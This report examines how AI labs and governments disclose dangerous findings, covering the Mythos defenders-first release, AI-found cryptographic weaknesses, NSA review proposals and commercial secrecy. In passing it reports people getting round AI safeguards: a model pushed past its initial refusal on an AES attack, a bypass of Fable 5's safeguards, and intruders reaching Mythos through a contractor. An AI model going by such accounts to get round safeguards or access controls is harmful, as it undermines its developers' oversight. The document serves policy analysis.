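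The 45 days give people time to install the patch. But a patch can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old software with the new, and AI has made this much quicker. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If attackers have similar tools, withholding technical details after a patch comes out protects users much less than it used to.

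Coordinated disclosure can also fail when there are too many flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the rest will take longer.

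The security company VulnCheck counted again about five months after the project began and found 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. This percentage understates the progress on repairs, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Of the roughly 2,300 it had reported and not withdrawn, maintainers had fixed about 9%. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true rate could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

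A strict 90-day deadline would therefore expose a lot of unrepaired software, but dropping the deadline would remove much of the pressure to repair it. It seems better to report the most dangerous flaws first, with a proposed fix attached, than to report every flaw as fast as a model can find it.

### Managed access

Managed access means that a group publishes a summary and gives the sensitive parts only to people it has checked. Microsoft's study of AI-designed proteins is the most fully described example.

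Microsoft first told people outside the project about the weakness in DNA-synthesis screening at a small workshop on AI and biosecurity, for which it had been preparing a case study. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the team's first technical report to 27 October 2023. Microsoft then brought in biosecurity organisations, policymakers and DNA-synthesis companies, and four of the companies helped to test and repair the screening software. This confidential work took ten months. Microsoft then waited until companies had widely adopted the patches, and the paper appeared on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the first report. The remaining year presumably went on adoption, peer review and deciding what to publish.

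The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now looks after the restricted material. Microsoft describes several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving anything.

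IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

Managed access lets some outsiders repeat the work, which they couldn't do if nothing were released. But it takes them time and limits what they can do. A scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted code may be unable to publish enough detail to prove it. The committee also has to judge who is legitimate, and an applicant from a well-known university will probably find it easier to convince them than an independent researcher will. The scheme fails if one approved user leaks the files.

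*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit NTI, applies the same approach to whole models. Access is stricter for riskier tools, so that not every user of a harmless tool has to fill in a form.

### Giving a model to defenders first

Anthropic used managed access for a whole model on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the code to exploit them. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

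The company expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair their systems before then. Defenders made some progress; Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day the model was announced and had used the model regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

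The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, so the incident may have done no harm. But criminals would have been less likely to let a journalist find out. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the intruders got in through a supplier. Anyone running such a scheme needs to check contractors as thoroughly as customers, and to watch for use that doesn't match any approved account. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can at least shut intruders out once it knows about them.

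Outsiders also had trouble judging Anthropic's claims. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He was probably wrong about the model's ability, or at least too sweeping. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. His complaint about the missing details is stronger, since few people could examine the findings. Anthropic couldn't publish most of them without exposing users, but it could have let more independent researchers check a sample in confidence.

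Defenders had exclusive use of this class of model for about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the US government issued an export-control directive. Anthropic had to suspend access, and later restored it. At the end of May, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched, so nine weeks was too short for that software. It may have been long enough for large companies, which can patch their own code.

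By October, Anthropic had replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. Managed access was now a permanent part of how it sells its models, rather than a step before general release.

### Silence

Publishing nothing keeps the details from attackers and doesn't hint that there is anything to look for. It also avoids Gidney's problem of telling people whom to threaten. But nobody repairs a weakness they haven't heard of, which is why Babbush and colleagues rejected silence about their quantum estimate. They note that even individual experts have argued both sides, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recently having supported total non-disclosure at one time and full transparency at another.

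Keeping a result secret stops working if an attacker finds it independently, and the researcher who found it first may never learn that this has happened. Secrecy is easiest to justify when no defence exists, few others could make the discovery, and a named person will reconsider the decision on a set date. When a defence does exist, privately warning the people who can build it is nearly always better.

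The table gives a starting point for each kind of result, along with the fact that should most readily change a reviewer's mind.

| Kind of result | Form of release | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem or finding that gives attackers nothing usable | Full publication | Someone names a realistic way to turn it into an attack |
| A weakness that maintainers can patch | Coordinated disclosure | Attacks have begun, or the maintainers can't keep up |
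| A weakness that will take years to remove | Publish the estimate of the danger now and withhold the method | Others can easily rebuild the method, so secrecy gains little |
| Sensitive data or code that specialists need to repeat a study | Managed access | The material is already public |
| A biological model with one hazardous area of use | Leave out the relevant data | Users can easily add the data back, so access needs limits too |
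| A model whose misuse is hard to predict | Staged release, with stopping conditions set in advance | Equally capable models are already available |
| A model that finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them | Access for defenders first | Similar models are public, and other defenders need it too |
| A result whose danger a specific test could settle | Embargo until the test is finished | Someone else is about to publish |
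| A method of causing severe harm with no known defence | Silence, with a date for reconsidering | A defence becomes possible, or others find the method |

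## A worked case: the cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids among the things cryptography protects. A cryptographic standard specifies the exact mathematics, so that one company's phone can communicate securely with another's server. Nobody can prove that a standard is safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret, depends on the unproven assumption that certain calculations are easier to do than to undo.

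Replacing a cryptographic standard takes years because a new method works only when both ends of a connection support it, organisations have to find every place where they use the old one, and some equipment can't take updates. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret systems, has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all of them.

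The United States was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. President Trump signed an order to speed this up in June 2026, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave agencies their instructions two days later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the federal deadline as 2030, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives it as 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Web browsers have moved faster, presumably because a few companies make nearly all of them and update them automatically. About 70% of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare already uses one of the new standards, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

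In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed three sets of cryptographic weaknesses and handled each differently. Anthropic published an attack on a scheme called HAWK in July and a set of papers on lattices in November. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were withholding other findings, which weaken cryptography that people use every day.

### HAWK: a few weeks' notice

According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that includes researchers at the university and the Dutch research centre CWI designed HAWK, an experimental digital-signature scheme, to resist quantum computers. The team had entered it in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses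 with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version, it cuts the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the demonstration takes a few hours but works against a weakened version the designers offered as a challenge. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

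Anthropic shared the attack with the designers in June, about four to eight weeks before publication. On 28 July, it published the full paper with demonstration code and coordinated a simultaneous announcement on NIST's public mailing list. The US government and some companies also received advance copies.

Those weeks gave HAWK's designers a chance to check the attack and think about a remedy before everyone else saw it. No product uses HAWK, so nobody needed the time for repairs. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and Green points out that efficiency was the whole reason for having it.

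A much longer embargo would have been hard to justify. According to Green, the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools, so another group with a similar model could probably have found it. Meanwhile, NIST would have been judging HAWK while overestimating its strength. The contest exists to expose such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. For example, in an earlier NIST contest, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

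Attackers gained almost nothing from the HAWK attack itself, but they may have gained more from the rest of Anthropic's post. It also described an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far from practical. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that existing work could not be improved. The post includes the messages that got it to continue, and Anthropic released a record of its reasoning at the key moment. Anthropic and academics at three universities also released a benchmark for measuring how well models break ciphers.

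These details are dual-use. They help cryptographers study what models can do, but they also show anyone else with a strong model that such a search is affordable and that the model may need encouragement. Publishing them was probably still right, since a determined group would soon have learned the same things by trying. But a review that considered only whether HAWK was in use would have missed these details, which are the part of the release most likely to help an attacker.

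Checking the results also took time. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack is far too slow to run. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. A laboratory may therefore hold a potentially dangerous result for weeks before it knows whether it needs to warn anyone.

Anthropic ended the post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world impact, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. By October at the latest, the company reportedly knew of a weakness in cryptography that people use every day. That date comes from the *New York Times*, as cited in Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026).

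### The lattice papers: two weeks with outside experts

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Hard problems about lattices underlie two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use to sign data. On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results about lattices, and on 30 November it published four papers, along with computer-checked proofs. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind both standards. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

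The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. Several members had received the results in advance. The group called the attack "galactic", a computer science term for an algorithm that is better in theory but needs far too much computation to use. Even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms by the usual estimate. Older attacks on the same standards need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

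The attack shows that enlarging each structured component of such a scheme would increase its resistance to quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach their higher security levels by using more components of a fixed size. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

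The embargo was productive because it gave outside experts time to work out what resources the attack would need against real systems. They did this within two weeks, partly by using AI models to optimise the attack, so readers had the answer on the day the papers came out. If Anthropic had published on 16 November, readers would have had only the company's word that the standards were safe for now.

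According to Martin, people on social media also falsely claimed during the two weeks that someone had broken RSA encryption. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. The timing suggests that word of the preview got out, though the rumours may also have come from people who had heard about the weaknesses the companies were withholding.

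Anthropic could have said early on that the lattice work did not affect RSA. But reporters would then have asked whether any other finding affected encryption in use, and by then the company apparently had one that did. METR trains its staff to avoid this situation.

Publication also created a risk that organisations would put off moving to standards that now looked less certain. Otto reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advised organisations to continue the move, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that depend on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can quickly replace any one scheme. The group asked NIST to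 standardise a wider range of alternatives, and AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each.

Two days after Anthropic's lattice papers appeared, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin could not tell that day whether the government meant those papers. The companies confirmed three days later that it did not. The government had seen the papers before publication, so it could have made this clear in its announcement. It may have been in a hurry, because the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

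### The weaknesses the companies withheld

In the joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said that American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The offices did not consider them "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare".

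On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better code can't remove them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

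Neither the government nor the companies have said which algorithms are affected or how badly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST's statement of 3 December names no algorithms, though in it NIST promises an earlier date for retiring the old standards. The public has had to rely on officials' hints, experts' guesses and anonymous sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) relays an interview that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave to the *Financial Times*. The table lists it with other accounts published by 8 December. The companies have not confirmed any of these details.

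| Whose account | What they say | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technical chief | The discovery is new and valid, concerns algorithms in use and poses no immediate threat | The NSA briefed the centre | Constantin |
| Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare | People should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected | He says Cloudflare received a briefing | Soghoian |
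| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software | Ordinary computers may be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves | Inference from the algorithms in the NSA's guidance | Soghoian |
| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | P-256, a very common elliptic curve, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | A source he considers reliable | Soghoian |
| *New York Times* | The weakness affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography, and exploiting it needs no quantum computer | Anonymous sources | Tangermann |
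| Axios | The companies have not cracked encryption but might be able to with enough computing power | Unnamed sources | VandeHei |

Most of the specific accounts point to elliptic curves, but they may not be independent, since several people could have heard the story from the same source. The accounts are even less informative about severity. Cryptographers call a system broken if an attack beats its intended security at all, even when nobody could carry it out in practice. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the problem as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

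The NSA also had to tell system owners what to remove. According to Matishak and Martin, its guidance lists several methods it hasn't approved for national security systems, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA suggests a large version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. It doesn't call any of the listed methods weak, but Valsorda took the list as a clue, and a foreign intelligence service could easily do the same.

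By 8 December, keeping the algorithm's name secret no longer gave much protection. Capable attackers already had good reason to look at elliptic curves, while a hospital or a small bank still had no official word on what to replace first. Once the guidance was out, the government would probably have done better to name the algorithm and keep the method secret. Official confirmation would have directed some more attackers to the right place, but it would have helped many more defenders. The companies could have backed it with a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum estimate.

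Soghoian worries that people without solid information will rush. A hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. He compares it with the preparations for the year 2000, when engineers had years to plan and test. The announcement also made the price of bitcoin fall sharply. But it prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their own moves to stronger encryption, which they would not have done if the findings had been kept secret.

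### The pauses and the NSA's proposals

The companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did.

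A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), is more definite. Its two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work largely stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that nobody had previously reported the pause at Google.

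According to the same sources, the NSA is considering three further restrictions. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking. The agency has shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

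On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. In the statement that Tangermann quotes from the *New York Times*, the agency denies "slowing down advances in technology" and describes its work with the laboratories as collaboration. Both claims could be true even if the NSA had asked for a pause in one kind of research, so the statement doesn't settle the disagreement.

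Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". This is more restrictive than his October remark that OpenAI shouldn't withhold a major scientific discovery, but he called encryption something of a special case. His reason is sensible up to a point, because a company can't easily judge what a foreign intelligence service already knows, and the NSA may be able to.

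Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports responsible disclosure, which can mean keeping a finding secret while people assess it and protect their systems, but she opposes slowing the search for such findings. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through open research and attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She published the article two days before Reuters described the proposals, so she was not responding to them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

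Soghoian told Reuters that the proposals would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right about the long run. The NSA could reply that it needs a monopoly for only a few years, or even a few months, while the most important systems change over. His objection therefore depends on how far behind the foreign companies are. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading figures in industry and independent experts also think research controls would damage national security.

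A second objection is that the NSA, which breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American systems, could exploit a weakness that it heard about first. In his blog post, Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the new weaknesses, which nobody outside the classified world can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, but he thinks that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. That would be a reasonable condition for any first look, since otherwise the NSA could delay a public warning while it used the weakness itself.

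According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic has lost nearly two months of work to the pause, which has frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. The government could also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it. The companies, which employ experts from all over the world, would then have to seek exemptions for them or leave important research to Americans. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had asked the laboratories to find out which systems resist attack, and they can't do much of that during a pause. A pause may prevent the discovery of a second weakness, but it also hinders research into whether the proposed replacements are sound.

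### The voluntary review of the early 1980s

The NSA has reviewed cryptography papers before. After academics invented public-key encryption in the 1970s, the agency feared open research would help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an arrangement that universities would accept. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any such restraint was unnecessary and would harm research.

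The NSA is known to have asked for changes to only a few papers, and academic cryptography flourished. This suggests that the review did little damage, but it doesn't prove that the review did any good, since nobody outside the agency can tell whether the changes kept anything useful from an adversary. Researchers kept working while the NSA read their papers, and the agency had to persuade them if it wanted something removed.

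The proposed first look resembles that arrangement and could work similarly if it had a deadline and left the final decision to someone other than the NSA. Security clearances and pauses go much further because they determine who may do the research at all. In 1981 the NSA was dealing with individual academics who could work with pencil and paper. Today a few companies own the strongest models, and the government can pressure them much more easily. That makes American research easier to control but doesn't affect a laboratory in Beijing.

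A request not to publish can fail even when the author accepts it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish some new ciphers designed by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers already had a copy and passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, but employees of both companies, officials in at least two countries and anyone who has attended the briefings now know about them, although many presumably don't know the method.

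### A short lead and a slow repair

An anonymous source told Reuters that, by some estimates, Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. Unattributed estimates from an anonymous source are a weak basis for policy, but the figure allows a rough comparison between the time a rival might need to find the withheld weaknesses and the time repairs will take.

Suppose Anthropic found the weakness in October and a Chinese laboratory could find it 90 days later, between 30 December and 29 January. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they took until the end of June, their less critical systems would be exposed for five or six months, even though both companies are rich and know exactly what the problem is. Federal agencies have until at least 2030, and Google's target before the announcement was 2029. On these assumptions, secrecy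 would stop protecting systems long before most of the world had changed its encryption.

The real period could be shorter, because Anthropic knew by October at the latest and may have made the discovery earlier. The announcement also gave rivals a reason to search, and press reports have told them where to look. But the period could be longer if the estimates compare models on sale, since the discoveries came from stronger internal models. Foreign laboratories would then be more than 90 days behind. A laboratory with a good enough model could also fail to find the weakness, or find it but lack the computing power to exploit it.

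OpenAI's own discovery should be the best evidence about rediscovery, but accounts of it differ. In their joint statement, the two companies say they found the weaknesses "separately". Tangermann, relaying the *New York Times*, says that OpenAI "replicated" Anthropic's finding in November. If OpenAI had no hint, two laboratories found the weakness independently within months of each other, and a third may do so soon. If OpenAI knew there was something to find, the case shows how quickly a strong laboratory can succeed with that knowledge, which every laboratory now has. Exact dates would help outsiders estimate how soon another laboratory might find the weakness. They might also help a rival estimate how much searching to expect, which could be why the companies are withholding them.

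If Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind and keep working on cryptography, the reported two-month pause in American research would use up about two-thirds of the American lead in that field. The loss would be smaller if American models kept improving during the pause, because researchers could then resume with better tools. The pause also leaves fewer dangerous results for a spy to steal, which has some value given that outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor. But defenders can prepare for a weakness only if someone on their side has found it, so a long pause looks harder to justify than keeping the methods already found secret.

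Withholding the methods was reasonable. Many systems depend on the affected cryptography, and their owners can't replace it quickly but can start replacing it without seeing an attack. Publishing the details might have let criminals use a weakness that so far only a few laboratories can find. Secrecy most benefits owners who can change their systems within months. In the delay model, if rediscovery takes three months on average, nearly two-thirds of the possible benefit of an embargo comes in the first three months. Secrecy doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can read them whenever it finds an attack, even if the owner has changed systems by then.

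Outside cryptographers lose the most from the secrecy. They received a paper and working code for HAWK, and an independent assessment of the lattice papers on the first day. For the withheld weaknesses they have only official assurances and press leaks, so they can't check how serious the problem is or whether it extends to related systems. The companies could help by letting a small independent panel examine the methods in confidence and publish its opinion of the severity, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group did for the lattice results. The companies haven't said when, or under what conditions, they will publish the methods. Unless something forces an earlier review, they could reconsider the decision in mid-2027, when their own migration is due to be complete, although many other organisations will still be exposed.

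## The criticism that review serves commercial secrecy

A company that withholds a result to protect the public also keeps it from competitors and from anyone who might use it to criticise the company. Outsiders see only that something has been withheld. The company decides whether the danger justifies the secrecy, and it may gain from the secrecy whether or not the danger is real.

Some critics suspect that companies use safety as a pretext for secrecy. To prove that, they would have to show that a company didn't believe in the danger, which outsiders can rarely do. Other critics assume only that honest reviewers tend to favour their employer in close cases. This is much easier to believe, and it is enough to justify asking for outside checks.

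In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a professor at George Washington University, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He was responding to a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes part of the criticism. Anthropic's risk reports and descriptions of its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

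### Keeping methods from rivals

On 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI launched as a nonprofit, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article that questioned whether AI research should be open. If AI improved very suddenly, he wrote, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued the company.

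Critics cite the email as proof that OpenAI never meant to stay open. It does show that OpenAI's founders were considering secrecy from the start. But OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016, so it is hard to dismiss the safety worry as a cover for sales. The email's self-interested reason was for openness, since publishing attracted staff. Companies that publish a lot may not be doing it for the public's sake.

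When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method from the technical report. It cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

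OpenAI was honest to name competition as a reason for withholding details, but readers still couldn't tell which reason applied to which detail. None of the details would have been much use to a fraudster or a poisoner, who could hardly afford to train such a model. The safety reason therefore had to be that publishing them would speed up AI development, a concern that calls for nearly the same secrecy as competition does. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would still have chosen the advisers and made the decision.

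Google had been more open than most companies, which hurt it commercially. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former research scientists there. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit,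 or results that made its Gemini model look bad beside others.

DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind also argues that researchers waste less effort because they now learn early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Early decisions do save effort, as they do in a safety review. The number of papers is less reassuring, because a company can publish hundreds and still hold back the few that matter most.

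Seven scientists is a good number for a story like this, though all are anonymous and some had left the company. None is reported as saying the embargo was meant to protect the public, and DeepMind doesn't seem to have defended it that way. The story is therefore weak evidence that companies use safety as a pretext, but better evidence that once researchers need permission to publish, managers can refuse it for commercial reasons too.

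The embargo also makes outside scientists wait six months for the research. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing work as important as AlphaFold, its protein-structure program, so readily under the new rules (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). AlphaFold may be a poor example, because the reported embargo concerns generative AI that competitors could copy. But if the report is accurate, she is right that other researchers will see less of DeepMind's work.

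### Keeping bad news from the public

How a company handles results that embarrass it is a better test of the criticism than how it handles results that would help a rival. A faster training method might be dangerous as well as valuable, so a company could have either reason to withhold it. Safety is rarely a reason to withhold a finding that the company's chatbot is worse than a competitor's, because such a finding rarely helps anyone do harm.

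According to the *Financial Times*, a current employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee also said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like hostile retaliation. A person close to DeepMind disputed this, telling the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix them.

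DeepMind had published such work before. In November 2023 a team that included its researchers described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* how to make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data. The team had told OpenAI of the flaw about 90 days earlier. DeepMind could still have blocked a later paper, which, if it exists, is still not public. It would help to know whether DeepMind told OpenAI privately about the flaws in that paper, since OpenAI could then protect its users without it. Otherwise, DeepMind's tact towards a competitor left OpenAI's users exposed.

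If both stories are true, DeepMind was not simply favouring Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also says work on the weaknesses of both companies' models was reportedly held back. Managers may have wanted to avoid trouble of any kind, which is a common motive in large companies but not a safety reason.

Google had faced similar complaints in 2020. That December, Reuters reported that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as analysing faces or classifying people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also reported that Google had asked researchers in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation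 systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In the same month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research, and she and the company disagreed about whether she had resigned.

Research on several of the listed subjects can cause harm. A method for inferring people's politics from their faces could help a repressive government, so a review before the work starts is reasonable. But a reviewer worried about such harm would ask the authors to leave out the method or the data. Asking for a more positive tone removes only the criticism and leaves the method in the paper.

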